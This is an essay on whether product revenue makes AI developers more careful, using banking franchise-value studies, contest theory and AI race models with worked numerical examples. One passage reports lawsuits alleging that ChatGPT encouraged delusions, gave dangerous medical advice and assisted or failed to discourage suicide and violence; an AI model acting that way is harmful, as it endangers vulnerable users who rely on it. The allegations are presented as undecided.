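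A developer financed entirely by investors or a state would still have rivals and might still cut corners to beat them. But it would have no customers to lose by delaying a coding agent for another month of testing, and it would have less reason to build agents just because they sell.

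## The case that developers with revenue have more to lose

Some people think revenue makes AI developers more careful because it gives them a business to protect. Economists first developed this idea for banks and have tested it there for decades. Fudenberg and Koh have since applied similar reasoning to AI developers.

### Why a profitable bank avoids gambles

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to its depositors. If risky loans pay off, the bank's owners keep the profit, but if the loans fail, depositors or the government's deposit insurance bear most of the loss. The owners therefore have a reason to gamble, though a failed gamble can also cost them the bank's licence and the future profits it would have brought. Economists call the value of those profits the bank's franchise value or charter value.

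Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) modelled this choice in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. In each period, a bank picks either a prudent investment or a gamble that has a lower average return but pays the owners more if it succeeds. A regulator closes any bank that can't repay its depositors. The bank gambles when the extra profit it expects this period exceeds the chance of failure multiplied by the value of its future profits.

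Suppose a bank earns 10 a year from prudent lending and values its future profits at nine times that, or 90. A gamble would add 5 to this year's expected profit but carries a 20% chance of closure. The expected loss is 18, so the bank stays prudent. If competition cuts its yearly profit to 2, its future profits are worth only 18 and the expected loss falls to 3.6. The bank now gambles, even though the expected gain and the chance of closure are unchanged.

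In the model, banks compete for deposits, a form of contested revenue, by offering higher interest. A bank that gambles expects to earn more on each deposit than a prudent bank does, so it gains more by outbidding its rivals.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that requiring owners to put more of their own money into a bank, as regulators often do, can make the bank more likely to gamble. The requirement gives owners more to lose today, but it also lowers the bank's later profits because this money is expensive to raise. A bank that gives enough weight to the future becomes more likely to gamble as a result. Hellmann and colleagues recommended adding a ceiling on deposit interest, which would leave banks with more profit to protect.

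### The evidence from banks

In the 1980s, an average of almost 100 American banks failed each year, the highest rate in half a century. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition was responsible. He estimated charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their book value, and measured risk by the bank's capital as a share of its assets and the interest it paid on large deposits. Charter values had fallen over the preceding decades as competition grew, and Keeley linked the fall to greater risk-taking. But deregulation also gave banks new ways to take risks, so the loss of charter value may not explain the whole increase.

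*Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) repeated the test on more than 100 bank holding companies between 1986 and 1994. It measured each company's franchise value at the start of a year and then the volatility of its share price during that year, so risk is less likely to have driven franchise value. A company whose franchise value equalled 5% of its assets was about 18% less risky than a similar company with none. The safer companies made just as many risky loans as the others, but having more to lose led them to hold more capital and spread their loans across more types of borrower.

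Later research is less favourable. In *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2005), Furlong and Kwan followed American banks up to 2003 and found that the effect weakened in the later years, even though average charter values rose substantially. They suggested that stricter capital rules and more alert investors were already restraining banks. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and de Nicoló called the evidence mixed and described mechanisms by which less competition makes banks riskier. With Jalal, they then studied about 2,500 American banks and 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. In both samples, banks facing more competition were less likely to fail.

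*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová) compared 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depend systematically on how researchers define competition and stability. *Bank competition and stability* (Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens, 2011) found that the effect of competition on stability also varies between countries. *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry* (Corbae and Levine, 2024) found that competition makes banks more fragile, but that better governance and tighter limits on borrowing can prevent this.

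Much of this dispute is about whether competition makes banks riskier. The argument about AI revenue depends on a narrower claim, that a company with valuable future profits takes fewer risks than a similar company without them. Demsetz and colleagues tested that claim more directly, and their result supports it. The contrary studies are less a reason to reject that claim than a reason not to protect AI developers from competition in the hope that higher profits will make them careful.

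The 2008 financial crisis raises a more serious problem for this argument. The Swiss bank UBS had a wealth management business that earned more than 30% a year on its capital. It built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives in two years, lost over $50 billion in 2008 and needed a rescue. The insurer AIG, one of only three American companies with the top credit rating, lost over $100 billion. *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) explains such cases with a model in which a bank chooses both the size and the riskiness of its gambles. A profitable core business lets the bank borrow more and so gamble on a larger scale, which can make the gamble worth the risk to the core business.

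AI developers can also use a successful product to raise money for a much larger and riskier project. They have raised much of this money by selling shares, and shareholders have more reason than insured depositors to worry about risk because they lose their money if the company fails. However, most of the loss from an AI disaster would fall on the public, which is in a similar position to the bank's creditors but has no contract with the company. A profitable coding assistant could therefore make a developer careful about that product while helping it fund a much riskier next model.

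### When profits hold two developers back

The banking models mostly cover risks that ruin one bank at a time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's haste can end both firms' profits. Both firms start level with safety, which advances at a fixed speed, *g*, expressed as a fraction of a firm's maximum development speed. If both firms race, they pull ahead of safety and face a hazard. They avoid it if both pace themselves by advancing at speed *g*.

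A firm's profit grows at rate *a* for each year of its own racing and shrinks at rate *b* for each year of its rival's. (These letters are unrelated to those in Naudé and Dimitri's model.) When both race, each firm's profit therefore grows at *a* − *b*. Firms also value a later dollar less than an earlier one, at a discount rate *r*. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, each dollar of current yearly profit gives a firm the following total value:

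Both race: 1 / (*r* − *a* + *b* + hazard)

Both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

With a discount rate of 0.3, *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 5. Racing is worth more than pacing if the hazard is below 0.1, roughly a 10% chance of disaster per year, and less if the hazard is higher.

This comparison shows which course is better for the firms together, but not whether that course is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing course alone. Fudenberg and Koh found three hazard ranges with different equilibria. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because either firm would gain by racing. Between that value and (1 − *g*)*a*, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)*a*, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. In the example, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.25.

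| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing only |

The middle row is the most troubling because both firms have a great deal to lose and would be better off pacing, yet each will race if it expects the other to race whatever happens. Suppose one firm paces, keeping its progress level with safety, for two years while its rival races. It falls one year's progress behind where it would have been, which lowers its later profits by 39%. It also avoids at most two years of hazard, which raises its chance of surviving by at most 49%. Multiplied together, these effects leave it with about 90% of what it would have had by racing.

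Expectations can also help the firms. Each can promise to pace as long as the other does and to race forever if the other breaks away. In the middle region, this threat is enough to sustain pacing, provided each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that develop models in secret and reveal them after a delay, which gives a firm that cheats time to build a lead. In the example with a hazard of 0.2, pacing survives any delay of up to about 4.6 years, but if the hazard is 0.12, a delay of just over eight months ends it. Independent evaluators inside the companies could help by revealing progress sooner.

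The profit motive restrains only some firms. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind develops at full speed until it catches up, because the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm. With a hazard of 0.2, firms that are level pause only if safety would catch up within about 1.6 years, because during the pause they give up growth while still facing the danger. This is discouraging if safety work is already struggling to keep up, as Amodei believes.

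The model also leaves out safety investment. Safety advances at the same speed however much the firms earn, so they can be careful only by slowing down. But the formulas show why faster safety work would help. If safety advanced at 90% of the fastest development speed, one boundary would fall from 0.1 to 0.02 and the other from 0.25 to 0.05. Firms could then sustain pacing even when the danger was much smaller, because they would give up less growth to keep level with safety.

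### Why the amount of revenue matters less than its source

Multiplying every profit in the model by the same number changes none of these results. With a hazard of 0.2, a firm with a yearly profit of $1 billion values pacing at $5 billion and racing at $3.3 billion. A firm with a yearly profit of $10 billion values them at $50 billion and $33 billion. The larger firm has ten times as much to lose but also ten times as much to gain from each improvement in its models, so it behaves the same way.

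Whether firms race depends on how steeply a firm's profit changes with its own capability and with its rival's. If both effects were half as strong, with an *a* of 0.25 and a *b* of 0.15, the upper boundary would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.2. By the same reasoning, the bank that earned 10 a year was prudent because its future profits were large compared with the gain from gambling. If both had been ten times larger, it would have made the same decision.

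Adding a fixed amount of secure revenue therefore has a different effect from multiplying all revenue. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and a better model would raise that by $2 billion, or 20%. If the developer also had $10 billion a year from long contracts that didn't depend on having the best model, the same improvement would raise its income by only 10%. It would have more to lose in a disaster, while its gain from speed would stay the same. Recent sales of AI products look more like contested revenue, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI after taking the lead in coding assistants.

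The amount of revenue matters when there is also a final prize of fixed value, which Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't have. In the two-team example based on the 2013 model, secure revenue worth half the final prize reduced the chance of disaster from 40% to 10%, but secure revenue worth a tenth of the prize would reduce it only to 34%. A developer that expects AGI to be worth far more than its present business will therefore not be much more careful to protect that business.

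Future income also restrains a company only while the company can count on it. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco wrote that franchise value can steady a bank, but that its protection has limits if depositors run. An AI developer whose customers can switch to a rival within days has less to protect than its current sales suggest.

### Punishment by customers, courts and insurers

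This section has so far covered only income lost through bankruptcy or a disaster, but customers and courts can also punish smaller failures. Askell and colleagues argue that these penalties encourage safety when a company expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time. But a company that underestimates the danger of its own product, as OpenAI did when it left its monitoring tool switched off, will spend too little on safety however much it stands to lose.

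Product liability law, which lets injured customers claim compensation, can push a company towards safety even when customers couldn't judge the risk beforehand. It works less well when the victims aren't customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition software, which governments could use to suppress political speech. If courts can't hold the developer responsible for such misuse, safeguards may cost it more than it gains from them. Microsoft, which sells this software, has asked for regulation that would make every company take precautions.

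Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how the penalties work for AI products. The company, whose service lets people talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. It was once worth more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December, a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform. The service will keep running, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

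The bankruptcy is a warning to investors in similar companies, although the lawsuits may not have been its only cause. It also shows the limits of legal punishment, because a company can't pay more compensation than it has, and its product can continue to exist after the company is gone.

Two days after Character.AI's announcement, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

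OpenAI has far more money than Character.AI had, which makes it a more attractive target for lawsuits and better able to pay. In this respect revenue supports safety, because a court can take little from a company that earns nothing. But the lawsuits concern harm to identifiable users, whose families can describe what happened and name the product. The cheapest way to avoid more of them is to improve protections for children and people in distress, which is a valuable safety investment but not work on catastrophic risk.

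Insurance could make developers pay for some risks in advance. An insurer that expected to cover the damage from an unsafe model would charge the developer more, or refuse coverage until the developer took precautions. To do this, the insurer has to judge the risk, which it can do for common accidents because past claims show how often they happen and what they cost. Insurers have no past claims for a disaster that has never happened, and they usually limit how much they will pay.

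### Disasters larger than the company

The owners of a limited company can lose everything they have invested in it, but usually no more. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and a disaster would bankrupt it and cause $10 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point is worth $100 billion to society but only $5 billion to the owners, so they will not pay for it if it costs $20 billion.

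Higher revenue narrows the gap between a precaution's value to the owners and its value to society, but doesn't close it. If the developer's value doubles to $1 trillion, the same precaution is worth $10 billion to its owners, which is still only a tenth of its value to society. The owners' share of the loss also shrinks as the possible disaster grows. Once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company, the owners have no additional financial reason to prevent a disaster ten times worse.

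The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so one that killed many people but left both firms in business would not affect their decisions. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took any of the wider harm into account.

A very large developer might not expect an accident to end its business. Demsetz and colleagues point out that governments are more likely to help a bank that gets into trouble at the same time as many others, which could weaken banks' reason to avoid risks they all share. In their data, banks with more franchise value reduced shared risks about as much as risks specific to themselves, so they may not have strongly expected a rescue. But if hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on one company's models, its owners could reasonably expect a government to keep it running after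 an accident, and so worry less about losing its revenue even as that revenue grew.

The financial motive to prevent accidents is strongest for those serious enough to close a company but small enough to leave courts and governments working. An AI system shutting down a national payment network might be an example. Preventing such accidents could also make larger disasters less likely, since preventing either requires control over what AI systems do. The motive is much weaker for a disaster that might destroy society, because nobody would be left to sue the company, and its owners would lose no more than in an ordinary bankruptcy.

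Owners and staff have other reasons to prevent such a disaster. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit because this gives a worst case, but they don't think the assumption is realistic. The people who run a developer would suffer along with everyone else, and many of them care about other people. But the founder of a company that sells nothing has the same reasons, and revenue adds little to them.

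## What payoffs along the way do to effort in a contest

Naudé and Dimitri's contest lasts one round, so a team never finds out whether it is ahead or behind. AI developers compete for years, watch one another's releases and change their plans. Contest theorists have studied both situations, mostly with models in which competitors choose only how much effort (money, staff or working hours) to put in. In these models, a payoff before the finish can raise or lower effort, depending on who can still win that payoff and whether it reduces the final prize.

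### One large prize or several smaller ones

In 1902, Francis Galton asked how a competition should divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and suggested a ratio of about three to one. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) revisits his question for an organiser who has a fixed sum to award and wants the largest total effort. Contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', and all bear the cost of their effort. If that cost rises in proportion to effort, or more slowly, a single prize produces the most effort. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before, several prizes may produce more.

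Moving money from the first prize to the second affects strong and weak contestants differently. The strongest contestant expects to come first, so it has less reason to work. Weaker contestants are more likely to come second than first, so they work harder.

Moldovanu and Sela give an example with three contestants and prizes worth 1 in total. Each contestant has a cost factor between 0.5 (the ablest) and 1 (the weakest), with every value equally likely. With proportional costs, a contestant pays its factor times its effort. With rising costs, it pays its factor times the square of its effort, and the best split is about 63% for first place and 37% for second. Their formulas give these efforts:

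| Contestant's cost factor | Proportional costs, one prize | Proportional costs, 63/37 split | Rising costs, one prize | Rising costs, 63/37 split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.86 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Average of all contestants | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Splitting the prize lowers average effort by 11% when costs are proportional to effort and raises it by 4% when costs rise faster than effort. *Choosing your own luck* recounts a stronger conclusion by Fang, Noe and Strack, who found that making prizes more unequal lowers effort when costs rise this way and contestants know one another's abilities.

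Each extra unit of effort probably costs AI developers more than the last, because chips, electricity and experienced researchers are scarce. A market that also supports a runner-up could therefore draw more total effort than one that rewards only the winner. But the gain in the example is small, and the most able contestant's effort falls by a quarter. If advanced AI arrives when the leading developer builds it, income for runners-up could delay its arrival.

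### Why followers give up

Interim revenue also arrives partway through the race, when developers can already see who is ahead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap between them narrows. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) described races in which firms compete hard while they are nearly level, but drop out once a rival is far enough ahead.

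*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) uses a two-stage race to show why a follower might drop out. The first of two firms to complete two equally difficult stages of research wins the final prize. Each firm can see whether the other has completed the first stage. A firm pays a fixed cost to stay in the race and a further cost for speed, which is its chance per year of completing its current stage. Each extra unit of speed costs more than the one before.

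Suppose the final prize is worth 3, staying in the race costs 0.25 a year, and a speed of *p* costs another *p*² a year. Suppose also that firms value future money as much as present money. If both firms have reached the last stage, each races at a speed of 1.08, and they spend so much that each firm's position is worth only 0.85. A follower still on the first stage would have to spend at least 1 on average to get there, which is more than the position is worth, so it drops out. With no rival left, the leader continues at a speed of 0.5, which makes the last stage cheapest.

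Followers sometimes stay in the race. Grossman and Shapiro proved that when both firms stay in, the leader is faster, and that both speed up if the follower catches up. The leader does worse in a level race, so it has a strong reason to finish before the follower catches up. In their simulations, followers were most likely to drop out when fixed costs were high and the prize was small. Frontier AI has very high fixed costs, but its final prize may also be very large, so it's unclear from the model whether a lagging developer would give up.

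### Prizes for single stages

In *Multi-battle contests*, Konrad and Kovenock (2009) added a prize for winning each stage. In their model, the competitor that puts in more effort wins the stage, but both bear the cost of their effort. Competitors choose their effort at random within a range, because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable amount.

How hard they try depends on what each gains by winning the stage instead of losing it. If the larger gain is *H* and the smaller is *L*, then on average:

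Total effort = (*L*/2) × (1 + *L*/*H*)

Chance that the competitor with the smaller gain wins = *L*/(2*H*)

The competitor with the smaller gain, *L*, expects no profit, while the one with the larger gain, *H*, expects a profit of *H* − *L*. If their gains are equal, together they spend the whole gain and neither expects a profit.

Suppose two equally able developers compete for a final prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two stages. If each wins one, both have 100 to gain from the third, so they spend 100 between them on it and expect no profit. A developer that lost the first stage therefore gains nothing by winning the second and forcing a third, so it gives up, and the leader takes the prize without further effort. Both developers know this at the start, so they spend 100 between them on the first stage.

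If winning each of the first two stages also earns a prize of 20, the follower can gain 20 by winning the second stage, though it still expects no profit from the third. The leader can gain 120, because it would collect both the stage prize and the final prize. The follower wins the second stage with probability 20/240, or 8.3%. If it does, it has an even chance in the third stage, so its overall chance of winning the final prize rises from zero to 4.2%.

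Total effort can also be higher when the follower is far behind than when it is close. In a longer contest with a final prize of 100 and 20 for every stage, Konrad and Kovenock's formulas give a total effort of 120 in a stage that starts level, 11.7 when one competitor is a single win behind, and 20 when it is two or more behind. A competitor that far behind wins the next stage half the time. The leader would still be ahead after losing that stage, so both compete only for the stage prize. Similarly, an AI developer with little hope of reaching AGI first might compete as hard as the leader for this year's customers.

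Stage prizes matter less when the final prize is much larger. If the final prize in the example were 1,000, a developer that lost the first stage would have only a 0.5% chance of winning that prize.

### Adding prizes and dividing one

How stage prizes affect total effort depends on whether they are added to the final prize or taken out of it. Sela and Tsahi (2020), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions*, studied contests in which an organiser divides a fixed sum between stage prizes and a final prize. They proved that the division does not affect total effort when competitors are equally able. The table compares both arrangements in the example above.

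| | Final prize only | Stage prizes taken out of the final prize | Stage prizes added to the final prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final prize | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Prize for each of the first two stages | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Effort in the first stage | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Effort in the second stage | 0 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Effort in the third stage, if it takes place | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Average total effort | 100 | 100 | 140 |
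| Chance of winning the final prize after losing the first stage | 0% | 6.3% | 4.2% |

In all three contests, each developer starts with an even chance of winning the final prize. Dividing the prize keeps the follower competing but lowers the stakes in the third stage from 100 to 60. Adding prizes leaves the third stage as intense as before and raises total effort by 40, the full value of the new prizes.

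Stage prizes affect effort differently when competitors have unequal ability. Suppose one developer achieves twice as much as its rival for the same cost. With only a final prize of 100, the stronger developer wins without either side making an effort, because the weaker one can't expect a profit even after winning the first stage. Moving 40 of the 100 into prizes for the first two stages raises total effort from zero to about 33. Keeping the final prize at 100 and adding 40 in stage prizes also gives about 33. In both cases the weaker developer competes for the stage prizes, and the size of the final prize makes little difference.

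Sela and Tsahi found that some division of the prize always draws more effort from unequal competitors than a single final prize. This result assumes that the competitor who makes the greater effort always wins. In *How to split the pie*, Feng and Lu (2018) allowed for luck in contests between equals with a fixed prize budget, and found that a single prize draws the most effort when effort only weakly influences who wins.

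Interim revenue usually resembles an added prize, because customers who pay for a coding assistant today don't reduce the value of reaching AGI. Sela and Tsahi note that additional prizes raise effort in almost any form of contest. But interim payoffs sometimes shrink the final prize. A government with a fixed budget might pay for milestones by offering less for the final system. A successful product can also reduce what its developer gains from AGI, if AGI would mainly replace sales the developer already makes.

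Only contested revenue acts as a stage prize. Secure revenue is the same whether a developer wins or loses the stage, so it has no effect on effort in these models.

### How a stage payoff can bring the finish forward

You can't tell from total effort when the race ends. Grossman and Shapiro's model includes time. Its first stage has no value of its own, but the equations can include a payoff for completing it. In the earlier example, the follower dropped out because catching up cost at least 1 and was worth 0.85. If completing the first stage also earned the follower 0.3 from a product, catching up would be worth 1.15 and the follower would stay in.

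The effect of an interim payoff on effort depends on whether the second firm to complete the stage can still earn revenue from the market. The table compares a payoff that only the first firm to finish receives with one that every firm receives when it finishes.

| | No stage payoff | 0.3 for the first firm only | 0.3 for each firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each firm's speed at the start | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
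| Leader's speed once ahead | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Follower's speed | Drops out | Drops out | 0.54 |
| Follower's chance of winning the final prize | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Average total spending | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.65 |
| Average time to the finish, in years | 2.65 | 2.58 | 1.68 |

A payoff for the first firm alone makes both firms go faster at the start, but the follower still drops out and the race ends only slightly sooner. A payoff for each firm makes both go more slowly at the start, because taking the lead no longer makes the rival drop out. Once one firm is ahead, it goes about 50% faster than it would without the payoff, because the follower is still in the race, and the race ends more than a third sooner.

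The size of the payoff matters too. With less than about 0.15 for completing the first stage, the follower would still drop out.

The market for AI products seems to have room for latecomers. OpenAI started selling access to its models well before Anthropic did, yet Anthropic overtook it in revenue. In such a market, interim revenue may speed up the race more by keeping rivals close behind the leader than by rewarding the leader.

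### Tests in the laboratory and on the tennis court

Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, tested the effect of stage prizes on students. In two of the groups, players competed for a final prize of 100 tokens, and one of these groups could also win 25 tokens for each stage. A higher bid improved a player's chance of winning a stage but didn't guarantee it. Because luck plays a part, a player who loses the first stage shouldn't give up completely. In theory, that player's chance of winning the second stage is 25% without a stage prize and 37.5% with one.

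| | Predicted effort per player | Observed effort per player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final prize only | 32.0 | 60.8 |
| With added stage prizes | 50.5 | 76.3 |

The stage prize raised effort by about 25%, less than the predicted 58%. One reason is that players already spent almost twice the predicted amount without it. Another is that followers increased their effort after losing the first stage, when the theory predicted a sharp cut, so the prize had less discouragement to overcome. The prize made no statistically significant difference to how often the contest ended after two stages.

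Results from other experiments differ on how followers behave. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model and found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and a widening gap didn't leave the leader almost alone in the race. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found a pattern closer to the theory. Effort was highest among players who were level, lower among leaders and lowest among followers.

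The best field evidence comes from the Davis Cup, in which national tennis teams play up to five matches against each other. In 2009, the sport's ranking body began awarding ranking points for individual matches. Iqbal and Krumer (2019), in *Discouragement effect and intermediate prizes in multi-stage contests*, compared 2,447 matches with and without such points. Without points, players performed worse when their team was behind. With points, this effect disappeared, and a favourite whose team was behind was almost 20 percentage points more likely to win.

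Iqbal and Krumer checked that stronger players entering for the points didn't explain the result. But players keep their ranking points for themselves and share a victory with their team, so the points may have motivated them more than an equally valuable stage prize would motivate a company. Together, the tests are stronger evidence that adding stage prizes raises effort than that followers give up without them.

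### Effort without a safety choice

In all these models, as in Naudé and Dimitri's, competitors exert effort only to win, so they could put all of it into capability research. They would have to do safety work only if customers or regulators refused to pay for an unsafe system.

Disasters also cannot happen in these models, so a developer never has a reason to slow down to protect its income. Keeping followers close does no harm either, whereas in the 2013 model a close rival makes the leader cut its precautions. Calculating whether a stage prize makes the final system more dangerous requires a model in which developers choose their level of safety as well as their speed.

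## Race models with both product income and safety choices

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers earn product income every round and choose whether to take precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can be careful only by slowing down. In Han and colleagues' race, product income favours safety mainly when customers can quickly stop buying from a developer that cuts corners.

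### A race that pays in every round

Two developers compete for a final prize. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The model has seven quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *b* | Product income that the two developers share each round | 4 |
| *c* | Cost of precautions per round | 1 |
| *s* | Speed without precautions (speed with them is 1) | 1.5 |
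| *W* | Rounds that a safe developer needs to finish | 100 or 1,000,000 |
| *B* | Final prize | 10,000 |
| *f* | Chance per round that customers find out about skipped precautions | 0 to 1 |
| *p* | Chance of disaster for a developer that never takes precautions | 0 to 1 |

The developers share product income in proportion to their speed, so an unsafe developer takes 60% of the market from a safe one. All of this income is contested revenue. If customers find out that a developer has skipped precautions, they refuse its product for that round, and a rival they still trust collects the whole 4. Each developer's average income per round, before the final prize and the risk of disaster, is:

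| Developer and rival | Formula | No detection | 50% detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, rival safe | *b*/2 − *c* | 1 | 1 |
| Safe, rival unsafe | (1 − *f*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *fb* − *c* | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe, rival safe | (1 − *f*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe, rival unsafe | (1 − *f*²)*b*/2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Without detection, a developer gets a higher payoff from skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. With a 50% chance of detection, taking precautions gives a higher payoff against an unsafe rival, and skipping them gives only a slightly higher payoff against a safe one.

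The developer that finishes first wins the final prize, and developers that finish together split it. An unsafe developer finishes in two-thirds of the time a safe one takes, but it may then suffer a disaster that wipes out the prize and all the product income it earned during the race. The risk of disaster is proportional to the share of rounds in which it skipped precautions.

### When the final prize is near and when it is far off

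In a race of 100 rounds, the final prize averages 100 per round, far more than the product income of 4 per round. In a race of a million rounds, the prize averages only 0.01 per round, so nearly all the money is product income. The two sources are equal at 2,500 rounds.

Han and colleagues then modeled a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe development spreads more easily than unsafe development if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. In the 100-round race without detection, a safe developer averages 51 per round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, a total of 51.6. Before the risk of disaster is counted, an unsafe developer averages 152.4 against a safe rival and 77 against an unsafe one, a total of 229.4. The risk has to be at least 78% to bring the unsafe developer's total below the safe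 developer's.

The same calculation for other races gives the lowest risk of disaster at which safe development has the advantage:

| Rounds | Final prize per round | No detection | 50% detection | Certain detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 78% | 77% | 76% |
| 2,500 | 4 | 73% | 59% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 68% | 33% | Any risk |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 64% | Any risk | Any risk |

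A distant prize encourages safety much more when unsafe developers can be caught than when they can't, because an undetected unsafe developer still takes customers from a safe one. A developer that is caught loses only that round's product income and keeps its chance of the final prize. In a short race, this penalty is so small that even certain detection has almost no effect. In a very long race, a detection chance of about 49% per round is enough to make precautions worthwhile, even if disasters never happen.

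Customers and regulators can therefore punish a developer during the race by reducing its product income. This works only if they can tell which developers skipped precautions and if the income is large compared with the prize. The model's result thus applies better to faults that customers notice than to catastrophic risk.

Rivals can also punish unsafe development. Han and colleagues included developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's choice from the previous round. In a very long race without detection, these developers have the advantage over unsafe ones once the risk of disaster passes 25%. For developers that always take precautions, the threshold is 64%. In a short race, copying doesn't help, because the unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it.

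### How the assumptions affect the result

In the very long race without detection, raising product income from 4 to 8 lowers the required risk from 64% to 41%. The cost of precautions stays at 1, so a developer with more income can more easily afford them. This resembles the argument that revenue pays for safety, but it depends on the cost staying fixed. If the cost doubled along with income, the required risk would stay at 64%. In the 100-round race, doubling product income lowers the required risk by only about one percentage point.

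The model probably overstates how much product income discourages risk-taking. In the model, a disaster takes away past income as well as the final prize, but a real company would already have spent much of that income. If an unsafe developer lost only the final prize, the risk of disaster would have almost no influence on its choices in a very long race, and only detection could make precautions worthwhile.

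Han and colleagues also compared what developers do with what would earn them the most as a group. In the 100-round race, developers would all be better off taking precautions if the risk of disaster were above about 33%, yet unsafe development spreads whenever the risk is below 78%. They recommend regulation when the risk is between those values. In a very long race with 50% detection, developers take precautions even when the risk is below 33%, although they would earn more without them. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to take more risks in that case.

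That advice doesn't apply to catastrophic risk, because it is based on a welfare measure that averages the developers' payoffs and leaves out harm to anyone else.

Several extensions make unsafe development more attractive. With five developers in the short race, the required risk rises from 78% to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to deny the others the prize. If a disaster also ruins the safe rival, the required risk in a very long race without detection rises from 64% to 74%, because a safe developer then loses its income in the rival's disaster and gains less from caution. This change makes almost no difference in the short race, where a safe developer with an unsafe rival already has little to lose.

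In a very long race, longer punishments have the opposite effect. If customers avoid a developer for many rounds after catching it, the result is the same as if detection were certain. In the short race, longer punishments change nothing.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) changed who competes with whom. Unsafe development becomes less common in both short and long races when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected companies. Arranging the developers on a regular grid, where each has the same number of rivals, makes hardly any difference. The leading AI developers nearly all compete with one another, so their market resembles the original model more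 than it does the uneven networks.

None of these models lets a developer spend its income. Unsafe development is always 1.5 times as fast as safe development, however rich the developer is, so the models show how income changes incentives but not what a developer could do with a larger budget.

### Secure and contested income

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes what a developer keeps whether or not it wins the race from what it gets only by winning. In the model, several developers each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out every developer's payoff.

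If there is no catastrophe, every developer receives a secure stake, *S*, and one also wins a contested prize, *C*. (Gan uses other letters.) Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5 but doesn't guarantee the prize.

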